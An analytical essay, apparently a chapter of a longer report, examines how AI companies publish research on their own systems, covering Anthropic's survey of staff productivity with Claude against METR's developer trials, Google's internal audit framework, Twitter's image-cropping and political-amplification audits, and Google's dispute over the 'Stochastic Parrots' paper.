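METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations, but had no reason to think they put strong pressure on anyone. It also agreed, based on other evidence, that the risk was very low. But a company that follows up only with people who give inconvenient answers will tend to shift the result in one direction, even without pressuring them. So Anthropic's staff may overrate Claude in one survey and underrate it in another, and both errors would favour the company.

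### The 50 percent gain and METR's trials

Even employees who aren't trying to please anyone may not know how much AI helps. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tested this for METR in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They studied 16 programmers who had an average of five years' experience with their large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read. The programmers listed real tasks, which took two hours on average, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with versions of Claude from before mid-2025.

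The researchers measured the effect as the average time with AI allowed divided by the average time without it, minus one, and adjusted for how hard the tasks looked beforehand. Over 246 tasks, AI made the work take 19 percent longer. The programmers had predicted that it would save 24 percent of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20 percent. They misjudged the effect of AI even though their predictions of how long tasks would take correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without).

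Suppose, again only as an illustration, that Anthropic's staff misjudged the time AI saves them as badly as the programmers in the trial did. Those programmers believed that tasks took 0.80 times as long with AI, but they actually took 1.19 times as long. The true time was therefore about 1.49 times what they believed. Employees who think they get 50 percent more done in the same time believe that each task takes 0.67 times as long. Multiplying 0.67 by 1.49 gives roughly 1, so AI would save them almost no time.

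That is probably too harsh. Becker and colleagues warn against generalising from their trial, because its programmers knew their projects unusually well and the projects were large and old. Anthropic's staff also had newer models. The company's researchers add that employees said they avoided giving Claude the kind of work where METR found it unhelpful, and that the trial did not account for this skill in delegating.

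This defence is only partly convincing. Programmers in the trial could work without AI whenever they expected it not to help, but they did so in only 16.4 percent of the AI-allowed tasks for which the researchers had labelled screen recordings. The defence therefore holds only if Anthropic's staff are better than METR's programmers at choosing when to use AI. They may well be, but the evidence is what those staff said in interviews.

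Anthropic's records provide better evidence of a productivity gain. Engineers merged 67 percent more pull requests (accepted changes to the code) per day when the company adopted Claude Code. Becker and colleagues caution that such counts can rise without any gain in productivity, because people may split the same work into smaller pieces. The increase is also much larger than the survey implies. Productivity in the survey went from 20 to 50 percent above the level without AI, a rise of only 25 percent (1.5 divided by 1.2). Still, engineers would have to split their work a lot to produce a 67 percent increase without any real gain.

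METR no longer treats the slowdown as a guide to newer tools. METR (2026) reported on a second trial, which began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who had taken part in the first trial now finished tasks 18 percent faster with AI (with a range of 38 percent faster to 9 percent slower), and the 47 new recruits finished them 4 percent faster (15 percent faster to 9 percent slower). Both estimates are compatible with no effect.

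METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger, because many developers were no longer willing to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30 and 50 percent of those surveyed held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Its trial was therefore missing keen AI users, whereas Anthropic's survey probably had too many of them.

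A gain in speed can also be larger than the gain in value. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median estimates of the increase in their work's value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken far longer by hand but that the project hardly needed. Anthropic's staff listed similar dashboards among the work that nobody would otherwise have done. METR suspects that respondents to Anthropic's surveys overestimate their gains by counting the hours such work would have taken by hand.

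METR's employees reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR weakly favors the explanation that they knew about the earlier trial and corrected for it, though they may have overcorrected or may do different work. An employer's reputation may therefore lower employees' estimates as well as raise them. METR recommends that AI companies more carefully define the gain they want to measure and ask managers or productivity researchers about it.

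### What the transcripts can confirm

Anthropic's transcripts are good evidence that employees gave Claude longer stretches of uninterrupted work in August than in February. The complexity score is less reliable. The researchers' example of a 3.2 is fixing a common Python error, and their example of a 3.8 is building a caching system, which stores data for quick reuse. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a later Anthropic study that also used a privacy-preserving tool, explains that Claude made the classifications and that privacy rules kept staff from inspecting the underlying data by hand. If the staff study worked the same way, Claude was rating the difficulty of its own assignments.

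The researchers also conclude that Claude "requires less oversight", but the transcripts show only that employees gave it less. Engineers might send fewer messages because Claude makes fewer mistakes, or because they have become worse at noticing them, as some interviewees feared. Somebody would have to check the quality of the finished code to tell these explanations apart.

The figures for kinds of task are shares, because the researchers sampled transcripts in proportion and didn't measure the total amount of work. New features rose from 14.3 percent of use in February to 36.9 percent in August. The share would have risen just as much if employees had run about 143 sessions on new features in both months while total sessions fell from 1,000 to 388. Use very probably grew over those months, so the number of new features probably rose too, but the transcripts don't show by how much.

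The transcripts can't confirm the recalled figures from August 2024, because the earliest transcripts date from February 2025. They also can't confirm the 50 percent gain or the 27 percent of work that was new, because both depend on what employees would have done without Claude. The researchers found that 8.6 percent of Claude Code tasks were "papercut fixes", small repairs that people usually put off. This makes it plausible that Claude led to some extra work, but doesn't show what share of the work was new.

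### The acknowledgements and the work that followed

In the acknowledgements, Anthropic's researchers thank 23 people for ideas, discussion, feedback and support, without giving their job titles. One is Jack Clark, a co-founder who now leads the Anthropic Institute, which Anthropic describes as a way to tell the world what the company is learning about AI. The acknowledgements don't show whether he read or changed a draft, and the researchers don't mention any pre-publication review.

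They promised more concrete plans in 2026 for supporting staff through these changes. In its February 2026 study of AI agents, Anthropic reported that Claude Code's success rate on its staff's hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. A separate Anthropic report, which builds on the staff study, covered about 400,000 sessions by about 235,000 people. The company also began surveying its users in April and published the first findings in June (Anthropic, 2026). These studies reach far beyond one workplace, but a survey of Claude's users can't show whether Anthropic's own engineers are still able to supervise it.

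Clark and Marina Favaro made the boldest claim about the company's staff, also in June. They wrote that Claude now produced more than 80 percent of the code the company merged, and that engineers shipped about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025, as Fortune (2026) reported. Kwa (2026) argued on METR's website that this meant a researcher's effective output had at least doubled, provided that new code was as good and as concise, line for line, as old code. Some METR colleagues disagreed with the analysis.

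In a simple economic model where coding is half of the job, writing eight times as much code makes a researcher about 2.8 times as productive (the square root of eight). This assumes that the extra code isn't padding, but some of it may be. Programmers in METR's 2025 trial wrote 47 percent more lines per hour of forecast work when they could use AI. If all of that increase were padding, and Anthropic's code were padded to the same degree, researchers would really be writing about 5.4 times as much code, and the model would make them about 2.3 times as productive. Anthropic could narrow the estimate by having people check a sample of old and new code for padding. METR has since made its own assessment of how much AI is speeding up research at the company.

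## Google and Twitter publish on auditing their own systems

In 2020 a group of mostly Google staff published a detailed method for companies to audit their own AI systems, but did not include results from a Google product. A year later, Twitter staff published two audits of systems the company was using, and both gave Twitter's critics new evidence.

### Google's method and its invented clients

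Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, describe how employees can check an AI system before their company launches it. They argue that outsiders usually audit a product after it is in use and can see only its outputs. Employees can also examine the training data and unfinished versions, and can advise the company to drop a product before it hurts anyone. Eight of the nine authors worked for Google. The ninth, Inioluwa Deborah Raji, was a fellow at Partnership on AI, whose partners include Google.

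Their audit has five stages, which they illustrate with an invented consulting firm, Company X, and two invented clients. One client wants software to screen for child abuse. The other, Happy-Go-Lucky, Inc., wants photo booths that take a picture when the customer smiles.

In the scoping stage, auditors establish what the product is for and which of the company's principles apply. The product team hands over its requirements document. The auditors write an ethical review, with input from independent experts and marginalised groups, and a social impact assessment, which estimates how serious the harm could be. A bad screening tool could lead to a child's death or break up a family, while a bad smile detector would mostly annoy or exclude customers.

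During mapping, auditors identify the people involved in building the system and work out how its parts fit together. They read the records of earlier versions and interview engineers about assumptions that may not show up in performance figures. They also start a "failure modes and effects analysis", a safety engineering method for listing in advance how a product could fail and what would follow. The smile detector, for example, might not work for customers with autism or for people from cultures where smiling in photographs is less common.

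Artifact collection is mostly paperwork. Auditors use a checklist to make sure they have every document they need. These include a "model card", which describes a model's intended uses and its performance for different groups, and a "datasheet", which explains how the data was collected. If a document is missing, auditors can sometimes make the product team write it, or write it themselves.

In the testing stage, the auditors try to make the system fail. They record the results and chart each risk by its likelihood and severity. In the last stage, reflection, they compare the results with the company's principles, agree on a repair plan with the engineers, and put everything into a design history file and a summary report. Company X might retrain the smile detector on more varied faces and go ahead with it, but cancel the screening tool.

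These examples explain the method well but can't show whether it works. Raji and colleagues call their procedure "validated" but report no trial of it. They write that the smile detector performed worse for some groups but give no error rates. Their supplementary material includes sample documents for the photo booth but leaves out experimental results, interview transcripts, the design history file and the summary report. In a real audit, those documents would contain most of the findings.

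Readers therefore can't learn whether Google had audited any product in this way, what its auditors found, or whether a bad result ever delayed a launch. Raji and colleagues also don't specify which systems to audit or how unequal a system's performance may be before the company has to fix it. A company could follow all five stages and then choose a threshold that its product already meets.

Raji and colleagues had innocent reasons to invent the clients, since a real case could reveal trade secrets and might suit only one kind of company. But inventing them also gave Google's own reviewers little to object to. Raji and colleagues admit that internal auditors share an interest with the people they audit, and they warn against audits that become "acts of reputation management". They want internal audits to supplement external ones, yet their procedure doesn't require a company to publish the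 summary report. Two of Raji's co-authors, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, later lost their jobs at Google amid a dispute over another paper.

The paper is still useful to outsiders because it names documents they can request. A regulator can ask a company for its failure analysis or design history file, and would learn something if the company had neither.

### Twitter tests its image cropping

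Twitter began cropping photographs with machine learning in 2018. Its model gave every part of a picture a "saliency" score, a prediction of how likely people were to look there first, and the software cropped the picture around the highest-scoring point. In September 2020, Colin Madland, a white PhD student, posted that the software favoured his face over that of a Black colleague. Other users soon ran their own tests.

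Twitter replied in a blog post, *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020). It had tested the model before launch, with 200 trials for each pair of demographic groups, and its analyses had not shown racial or gender bias. It admitted that it should have published those results and promised to share the findings of a new test.

Three Twitter employees published the new analysis in *Image Cropping on Twitter* (Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, 2021). They took photographs of celebrities from Wikidata, a public database, and sorted them into four groups: 621 Black women, 1,348 Black men, 213 white women and 606 white men. For each pair of groups, they drew one photograph at random from each, joined the two side by side, and recorded which one contained the point the model scored highest. They did this 10,000 times per pair. If the model treated two groups equally, each group's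 photograph would contain that point about half the time.

| Comparison | Share won by the first group |
|---|---|
| Women against men | 58% |
| White people against Black people | 54% |
| White women against Black women | 57% |
| White men against Black men | 52% |
| White women against Black men | 63.5% |

The first four figures come from Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021), which gives them as differences from 50 percent. They confirmed users' complaints and show that the company's first test was too small to be reliable. Chance alone can easily shift the result by seven points either way in 200 trials, compared with one point in 10,000. A test of 200 trials would therefore detect a true split of 54 to 46 only about one time in five.

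However, that margin covers only the error from random sampling within this collection. With 213 white women and 10,000 draws, each woman's photograph appeared about 47 times in every comparison, and a different set of 213 could have given a somewhat different result. The people were also celebrities, whose portraits may not resemble ordinary users' snapshots.

Yee and colleagues couldn't fully explain the racial difference. When they scored each photograph separately and then compared the scores, the preference for white men over Black men reversed, the preference for white women over Black women shrank, and the preference for women over men persisted. The scores evidently depended on the whole picture and not just on each face. Most of the photographs had dark backgrounds, so lighter skin may have stood out more. This fits with a Twitter user's informal test, which put faces on a white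 background and favoured Black people. The researchers call their explanations speculative and add that contrast would not excuse the unequal results.

Yee and colleagues didn't study whether the eye-tracking data used to train the model were biased. It also isn't entirely clear what those data were. An outside study, *Auditing saliency cropping algorithms*, points out that they name three public datasets, while a Twitter blog post also mentions "some third-party saliency data".

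The software always cropped around the single highest-scoring point, which could make small differences in score matter more. If two faces score 0.51 and 0.49, every preview of that picture shows the first and cuts out the second.

The researchers also tested the accusation that the model cropped pictures to women's bodies, and found no evidence of it. Among 100 photographs of each gender, at most three crops missed the head, and those focused on things like jersey numbers and badges. The researchers describe this check as preliminary. Even with no such crops in a sample of 100, the true rate could be as high as 3 percent, which would be a lot of pictures on a site of Twitter's size.

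Yee and colleagues also recommended that Twitter stop cropping pictures by saliency. They argued that equal results for every group would not be enough, because software can't understand what a crop means in context and users should decide how to present themselves.

By then the company had largely accepted this. It had promised in October 2020 to rely less on the model, tested uncropped photographs in March 2021, and introduced them for everyone on its phone apps shortly before it announced the study's results on 19 May. The study therefore criticised a feature that Twitter was already retiring, which made it much less risky to publish. The company also released the code so that others could repeat the analysis. The retirement was slow, though, and in September a spokesperson still called it "a work in progress", according to Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes* (2021).

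### Politicians on the home timeline

Outsiders could test the cropping by posting pictures, but they had no comparable way to find out which politicians Twitter's ranking favoured. When the company introduced a personalised home timeline in 2016, it kept a random 1 percent of users on the old one, which showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Ktena and colleagues, 2021) compared this control group, which included nearly two million daily active accounts, with another random 4 percent of users who had the personalised timeline.

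They studied posts from 3,634 accounts of national legislators in seven countries between 1 April and 15 August 2020. They counted a user as reached if at least half of a post stayed on the screen for half a second, and defined amplification as:

(share of the personalised group reached ÷ share of the control group reached) − 1

An amplification of zero means a post's audience was proportionally the same in both groups, and 100 percent means personalisation doubled it. The researchers then compared each country's largest mainstream left-wing party with its right-wing counterpart. The right-wing party had significantly higher amplification in six countries, and there was no significant difference in Germany. The gap was widest in Canada, where the figures were 43 percent for the Liberals and 167 percent for the Conservatives. In the United Kingdom they were 112 percent for Labour and 176 percent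 for the Conservatives. Leaving out top government officials made little difference.

But the researchers found no significant link between party and amplification when they compared individual politicians in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada. Both results can be true because politicians in the same party share some of their audience. Suppose two politicians from the same party each reach 100 people on the old timeline and 200 on the personalised one, so each has an amplification of 100 percent. If they reach the same 100 people on the old timeline but separate groups of 200 on the personalised one, their party's audience grows from 100 to 400, an amplification of 300 percent. If they reach separate groups of 100 on the old timeline but the same 200 people on the personalised one, the party's audience stays at 200, an amplification of zero.

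The study shows that personalisation helped the main right-wing parties reach more people, but not that a typical right-wing politician got a bigger boost than a left-wing one. A small difference between individuals could still exist, but it would be hard to detect because amplification varied so much within each party, from below zero to 400 percent.

Twitter could use this finding to answer conservatives who accused it of suppressing them, but it also gave people on the left grounds for complaint. The study found no sign that the ranking favoured far-left or far-right parties over moderate ones. Under one set of bias ratings for American news sources, the ranking amplified the partisan right slightly more than the partisan left. Under another set, it amplified the partisan left noticeably less than most other categories.

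*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025) found that Twitter's ranking amplified posts that readers rated as more partisan and more hostile to the other side. This is compatible with the results of Huszár and colleagues, because a politician from a moderate party can write a hostile post. But it means that their result for extreme parties is weak evidence about extreme content.

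The researchers acknowledge weaknesses in the experiment. Users in the control group still saw posts shared by people with personalised timelines, which probably made the measured differences too small. Twitter had also used earlier comparisons of the two groups to improve its ranking, so the system being tested kept changing. The personalised timeline also included posts from accounts that users didn't follow. The study therefore measures the combined effect of reordering posts and adding new ones.

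Huszár and colleagues didn't establish why the algorithm amplified the right more. In its announcement, Twitter argued that amplification is a problem if it results from how the company built the algorithm rather than from how people interact with it. That distinction is hard to maintain, because the ranking models learn from people's likes and replies, and the company chose to train them that way. If right-wing parties attracted more replies and the software promoted whatever attracted replies, both explanations would be correct. Twitter announced no change to the ranking and said it needed more analysis to decide what, if anything, to change.

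The company offered other researchers aggregated data on request but withheld the underlying records for privacy reasons, so they could check the calculations but couldn't repeat the experiment. Outsiders who recruit their own participants get much less precise estimates. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* used data from 51 far-left users to estimate that Twitter amplified messages from their far-left friends by 21.8 percent, with a range of 5 to 42.6 percent.

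### Why Twitter published

Public complaints largely explain why Twitter published the cropping study. Thousands of people had seen the problem, and anyone could demonstrate it with two photographs, so the company would have gained little by staying silent. While the analysis was still under way, Twitter also publicly promised to share the findings. This is good evidence against selective publication, because the company would have had to break its promise to withhold a bad result.

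Twitter's promise to publish the political study is weaker evidence. In April 2021, Twitter announced that it would publish three analyses in the coming months, Rappler reported. One was the cropping study. According to DIGIT, the other two would examine how the home timeline treated racial groups and how it treated political content in seven countries. But the journal PNAS had received the manuscript of the political study, by Huszár and colleagues, in December 2020. Twitter was therefore promising to release a study that its employees had already written, and it presumably knew the findings. Still, outsiders couldn't have forced Twitter to publish, since the evidence came from an experiment that only Twitter could run.

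Leadership support mattered as well. Rumman Chowdhury, who became director of Twitter's Machine Learning Ethics, Transparency and Accountability team in early 2021, spoke with the policy and communications staff and the chief technology officer before taking the job. In Tech Brew's *A 'building the plane as you fly it' moment* (2021), she listed access to leadership among the things a responsible AI team needs. She also said a job that consisted only of publishing papers would disappoint her, because people inside a company have a duty to change its products.

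That summer her team invited the public to find more faults in the cropping model, for prizes of up to $3,500. The winner showed that it preferred young, slim and lighter-skinned faces, and the finding drew bad headlines. The team needed cooperation from legal, security and marketing staff to hold the contest. Tech Brew reported that product lead Jutta Williams got past delays by reminding people that the chief technology officer, Parag Agrawal, had approved it. This worked well, but it left the team's freedom heavily dependent on one executive's goodwill.

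The team also had a mandate to publish. When Twitter introduced its responsible machine learning programme in April 2021, it said it would share what the team learned, possibly including failed attempts to fix problems. An employee with an awkward result could point to that statement, whereas Google's researchers had to submit each paper to reviewers who could find it unsuitable. However, neither of Twitter's two studies describes the company's pre-publication review, so it is unclear what the team had to negotiate or leave out.

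In a November 2021 Platformer article, *How Twitter got research right*, Casey Newton suggested another reason: Twitter had less to lose than Google or Facebook, because it was much smaller and the findings were unlikely to prompt a congressional investigation. He also warned that teams like Chowdhury's can disappear in budget cuts or a reorganisation.

### The team's dismissal

Elon Musk completed his purchase of Twitter in late October 2022, and the company dismissed the ethics team about a week later. Chowdhury posted a screenshot that appeared to show her locked out of her work email. According to Gizmodo (2022), Kristian Lum, a researcher on the team, wrote that the company had let everyone go except one person.

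Musk was cutting costs across the company, and reports at the time suggested that about half of its roughly 7,500 employees would lose their jobs. The evidence doesn't show that he was punishing the team for its findings. But the team fared much worse than average, losing all but one member, and the new management evidently didn't think it needed this work. Management also eliminated the human rights team, and Amnesty International USA (2022) said it was "incredibly concerned" about both decisions.

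Twitter's commitment to publish came in a blog post, which did not bind a new owner. The team's earlier papers had brought the company praise and helped to improve a product, but they did not protect the researchers. The team was allowed to publish for about 19 months after the April 2021 announcement.

The last of the three promised analyses came out in the same month as the layoffs. In *County-level Algorithmic Audit of Racial Bias in Twitter's Home Timeline*, Belli, Yee and colleagues (2022) examined whether users of some races reached larger audiences than others. Twitter didn't normally record its users' race, so they matched American users to counties and compared the reach of posts with each county's racial make-up. This is a crude substitute for individual data, since a pattern across counties may not hold for the individuals in them. The study was nevertheless the first large audit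 of racial bias on the platform.

According to Fortune (2023), former employees told Wired that the company cut the team while it was doing "important new research on political bias". Anyone can still run the cropping tests with the published code, but researchers would need the company's data and permission to find out why the timeline favoured right-wing parties.

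## Google's 2020 review rules and the language-model paper it wanted withdrawn

Both of Twitter's audits would probably have needed extra clearance at Google. In 2020 Google added a "sensitive topics review" for papers on dozens of subjects, including bias in its own services and systems that recommend or personalise content. That November, managers ordered that a paper on the risks of large language models be withdrawn. Three months later, the two leaders of Google's Ethical AI team no longer worked there.

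### The sensitive topics review

Reuters described the new rules in December 2020, after seeing internal webpages and interviewing researchers. Three current employees said the policy began in June. Google asked researchers to consult its legal, policy and public relations teams before pursuing certain subjects, such as analysing faces or emotions, or sorting people by race, gender or political affiliation. The subjects also included China, Iran, Israel, the oil industry, COVID-19, religion, insurance, location data, home security, telecoms and self-driving vehicles.

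According to one of the webpages, "seemingly inoffensive projects" increasingly raised ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues. That is a fair reason to include some topics on the list, such as location data, because a study could expose people's movements. It is a weaker reason to include bias in Google's services, because a careful study may embarrass the company just by being accurate. Google's employees are better placed than anyone to do such a study because they can see the data.

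Reuters found that Google had asked researchers not to cast its technology in a negative light in at least three papers. Google declined to comment on the story. Jeff Dean, head of its research division, had said that month that its researchers had published more than 200 papers on developing AI responsibly in the past year. Three is less than 2 percent of 200, but the Reuters count is a minimum, and Dean's total doesn't show how many papers reviewers had toned down or stopped.

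### Edits to three papers

One of the three papers was about recommendation systems, which choose what users see on services like YouTube. A senior manager who reviewed it shortly before publication told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added, "This doesn't mean we should hide from the real challenges".

The paper's content changed as well as its tone. According to Reuters, a draft raised "concerns" that these systems could promote disinformation, unfair results, too little diversity of content and political polarization. The published version says they can promote "accurate information, fairness, and diversity of content", which turns three of the four dangers into benefits. The authors also removed every reference to Google's products. It is unclear who chose the new wording, so the authors may have gone further than the manager wanted. The paper was published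 without credit to Google's researchers, for reasons Reuters could not determine.

In the second paper, the authors softened a reference to mistakes by Google Translate. The third, *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, showed that a language model can reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from its training material, including a page of a Harry Potter novel. Its authors explained in a draft that this could infringe copyright or violate European privacy law, but removed that explanation after the company's reviews.

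Nicholas Carlini, one of the authors, described the changes in an email to hundreds of colleagues on 8 February 2021. He called the lawyers' edits "deeply insidious", according to Reuters' *Google to alter how it reviews research, recording reveals* (2021). By his account, the lawyers had required the authors to replace "concerns" with "considerations" and "dangers" with "risks", delete the words "breach" and "sensitive", and cut the finding that AI leaked copyrighted content, along with references to Google technology.

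Google denied that its lawyers were trying to control the paper's tone. It said it had no problem with the subject but had edited the paper thoroughly because it found some legal terms used inaccurately. That could explain why "breach", which has a legal meaning, had to be removed, but not what was inaccurate about "concerns" or why correcting legal terms meant removing Google's technology from the paper.

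Simonite (2021) reports in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* that, before 2020, internal discussions had already held up Google's first paper on fairness in machine learning for months. Margaret Mitchell, who later founded the Ethical AI team, had to attend rounds of meetings with lawyers about a paper on detecting smiles. She had chosen smiles partly because people have positive associations with them.

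Timnit Gebru, who led the team with Mitchell from 2018, had an easier time at her previous employer, Microsoft. She co-wrote a study there that found products from several companies, including Microsoft, were much worse at recognising the gender of Black women than of white men. She gave her bosses little warning that it covered Microsoft. A product manager questioned her, and Microsoft's research lab then promoted a newspaper article about the study on its homepage.

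### What "Stochastic Parrots" argued

In September 2020, about 40 Google employees met to discuss the future of large language models, AI systems that learn to predict words from huge collections of text. Nobody from the Ethical AI team was invited, although two other responsible AI teams attended. That month Gebru contacted Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and they began writing a paper on the models' risks. Bender brought in a graduate student, and Gebru brought in Mitchell and three others from her team.

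*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) reviews existing research and reports no new experiments. It begins with the environmental harm of making models ever larger, citing a 2019 estimate by Emma Strubell and colleagues that training one model, including an automated search for its best design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide. An average person is responsible for about 5 tonnes a year. The authors argue that the benefits go mostly to people who are already well off, while poorer people suffer first from climate change.

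Bender and colleagues then argue that a large collection of text from the internet isn't necessarily diverse. The text for GPT-2, an early model from OpenAI, came from pages linked on Reddit, where about two-thirds of American users were men. Developers then filter the text they collect, sometimes by discarding every page that contains any of about 400 "bad" words. Most of these words are about sex, so the filter can also remove pages written by and for gay and transgender people. When a collection is too big for anyone to document, its faults are hard to find. They want developers to budget for documentation and collect only as much text as they can document.

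Bender and colleagues also object that researchers who chase high scores on tests of language understanding are neglecting other approaches. They argue that language models manipulate the form of language without access to its meaning, so a high score may come from accidental clues in the test. This claim about how language works is disputed, but it matters to the rest of their argument because they call a language model a "stochastic parrot" that strings words together by probability "without any reference to meaning".

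The last group of risks arises because people read meaning into a model's fluent text. Extremists could use a model to fill message boards with recruitment material. A fluent translation can hide an error. Israeli police once arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" as "attack them". The paper also cites research showing that larger models are more likely than smaller ones to reveal personal data from their training text.

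### From approval to departure

Several senior people at Google knew about the paper early. When Gebru told Dean about it in October, he replied that it was not his area but he "would definitely learn from reading it". She submitted it for internal review on 7 October, and the company approved it the next day, according to Vice. The authors then sent it to the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency.

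On Thursday 19 November, Megan Kacholia, a vice president of engineering in Google's research division, called Gebru to a video meeting at short notice. Kacholia told her to retract the paper or remove the Google employees' names by 27 November, the day after Thanksgiving. Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, then received a document listing the paper's faults. Simonite reports that Kacholia told him to read it to Gebru but not send it to her, and he read it to her on Thanksgiving Day.

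Gebru sent a six-page reply on 27 November asking how she could revise the paper. She later told MIT Technology Review (2020) that she had hoped for "further conversation rather than just further orders". Kacholia answered on 30 November by asking her to confirm that she had withdrawn the paper or removed the names.

On Tuesday 1 December Gebru sent two emails. In the first, she told Kacholia she would take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent process for future papers. Otherwise she would leave once she had made sure her team could manage. In the second, sent to an internal mailing list for women and their allies, she accused the company of "silencing marginalized voices" and told colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity because it made no difference.

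The following night, Gebru learned from a member of her team that she had supposedly resigned. Kacholia had rejected the conditions and written that Gebru's employment should end "faster than your email reflects". She also wrote that parts of Gebru's message to the mailing list were "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager".

Dean told staff on 3 December that the company accepted Gebru's "decision to resign". Gebru says Google fired her. She told NPR (2020) that her team's word for it was "resignated". She described her offer as "if not then I can work on a last date" in tweets that Silicon UK reproduced in *Google Fires AI Researcher Timnit Gebru*.

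"Fired after threatening to resign" describes Gebru's departure better than "resigned". The two sides agree on most of what she wrote. She threatened to resign if Google refused her terms, which it was free to do, but she proposed to settle a leaving date later. Google made her departure immediate, partly because of her conduct, and an employer doesn't usually need a complaint about conduct to accept a resignation. Vice points out that California law treats employees as fired if they give a future leaving date and the employer then ends the job at once, though this doesn't quite fit because Gebru hadn't named a date.

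The conference accepted the paper nine days after Gebru's departure, according to Science for the People's *Stochastic Parrots*, and the authors presented it on 10 March 2021. Four names appear on it: Bender, Gebru, the graduate student Angelina McMillan-Major and "Shmargaret Shmitchell". Mitchell said through her lawyer that she had removed her name on Google's orders. The authors disclosed in the acknowledgements that there were seven of them and that "some were required by their employer to remove their names".

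### The late submission

Dean's first complaint, in the email that Platformer published, was that the authors had shared the paper one day before the deadline instead of the required two weeks, and had then submitted it without waiting for reviewers' feedback. The dates in Vice's report support his claim that the paper was shared only one day before the deadline.

Staff disputed that this was unusual, pointing to the 41 percent of approvals that came after the deadline. If they are right, to enforce the rule evenly Google would have had to reconsider at least two in every five papers. But the figures don't show whether the late papers covered contested subjects, and managers could reasonably be stricter with a critique of an important technology than with a routine technical result.

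The timing of the withdrawal order is harder to explain. Google approved the paper on 8 October, and Dean acknowledged that it "was approved for submission and submitted". Kacholia demanded its withdrawal six weeks later. The public relations and policy staff had known about the paper even longer, and Gebru wrote that in two months they had only asked her for updates. The paper's late submission for internal review could explain why reviewers objected after it had gone to the conference, but not why managers wanted it withdrawn instead of revised, since the conference had not yet accepted it and the authors still had time to change it.

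### The quality objection

Dean's other complaint was that the paper "ignored too much relevant research". He wrote that it discussed the environmental impact of large models but disregarded later work showing much greater efficiency, and raised concerns about bias but overlooked recent research on reducing it. He didn't name any of the missing papers in his email.

Reporters saw the version Google had objected to. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) counted 128 references and found that the draft mentioned several efforts to shrink language models, reduce the computing they require and measure their bias. The authors argued that these efforts weren't enough. Bender said she was "very open to seeing what other references we ought to be including".

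The published version, which has 158 references, shows that the authors could extend their literature review in time for the conference. It doesn't show exactly what they had left out in October, because they were still revising it in late January 2021, when they knew about Dean's complaints.

The published paper discusses research on efficiency, so the word "ignored" doesn't fit it on that point. Bender and colleagues name several methods for compressing a large model into a smaller one and acknowledge that the smaller models sometimes perform better than the original, but object that they still need a lot of data and computing power. They also discuss a workshop on efficient language processing, tools for measuring energy use, and proposals to judge models by efficiency as well as accuracy.

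Dean was more specific at a staff meeting in February 2021, where he objected to researchers using numbers "off by close to a factor of a hundred" when better ones existed, and to their leaving out Google's work on cutting emissions, Reuters reported. Gebru defended the citation by noting that many of Google's peer institutions had cited the same work. This shows that citing the work was normal, but its numbers could still be wrong.

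If Dean meant the 284 tonnes, the correction would matter, because dividing by a hundred gives about 2.8 tonnes, roughly half of what the authors say an average person is responsible for in a year. The 284 tonnes also come from a procedure that uses an unusual amount of computation, in which software tries out many designs. In the same 2019 study, training a version of Google's model BERT produced about 1,400 pounds of carbon dioxide, less than a four-hundredth of the 284 tonnes. The authors mention the design search but don't warn readers that it makes the figure atypical, which they could have done in a sentence or two.

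Dean's criticism about bias was better supported. The published paper covers in detail how researchers detect bias and why their automated tests miss some of it. It has very little on techniques for making an existing model less biased, apart from a suggestion that further training on carefully chosen text might help. The October version presumably lacked this material too, since the authors still hadn't included it in January, when they knew of the complaint.

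Google's objection to the paper's quality was legitimate but minor, of a kind authors normally address by adding a few references or a paragraph. Gebru had asked whether Google wanted her to add a section or remove one. She had also sent the draft to many of the researchers it cited, including some who built large models and some she expected to disagree with it.

Google probably did not normally hold papers to this standard. Dean wrote that the company aimed to "rival peer-reviewed journals" in rigour, but Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, said that reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material, "never for the quality of the literature review". His experience doesn't show how Google reviewed other people's papers. The conference's reviewers, who had no stake in Google's products, thought the paper good enough to accept.

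### The reputational objection

Some of the criticisms Bengio read aloud had little to do with missing references. According to Gebru's recollection and her notes from the time, as Simonite describes them, the document included a complaint that the paper painted too bleak a picture of the technology and a claim that Google had "engineered" all its uses of large language models to avoid the problems the paper described. If Google had evidence for that claim, the authors could have cited it to inform readers, but without evidence it was only a reason for the company to dislike the paper.

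Google had a commercial interest in language models. It had announced in October 2019 that its search engine was using BERT to help interpret queries, and search earned $26.3 billion in a single quarter of 2020. A Google employee with experience of the review process told Simonite that resistance grew "the closer the research started getting to search and ads". In May 2021 the company announced that large language models would play a bigger part in search and its voice assistant.

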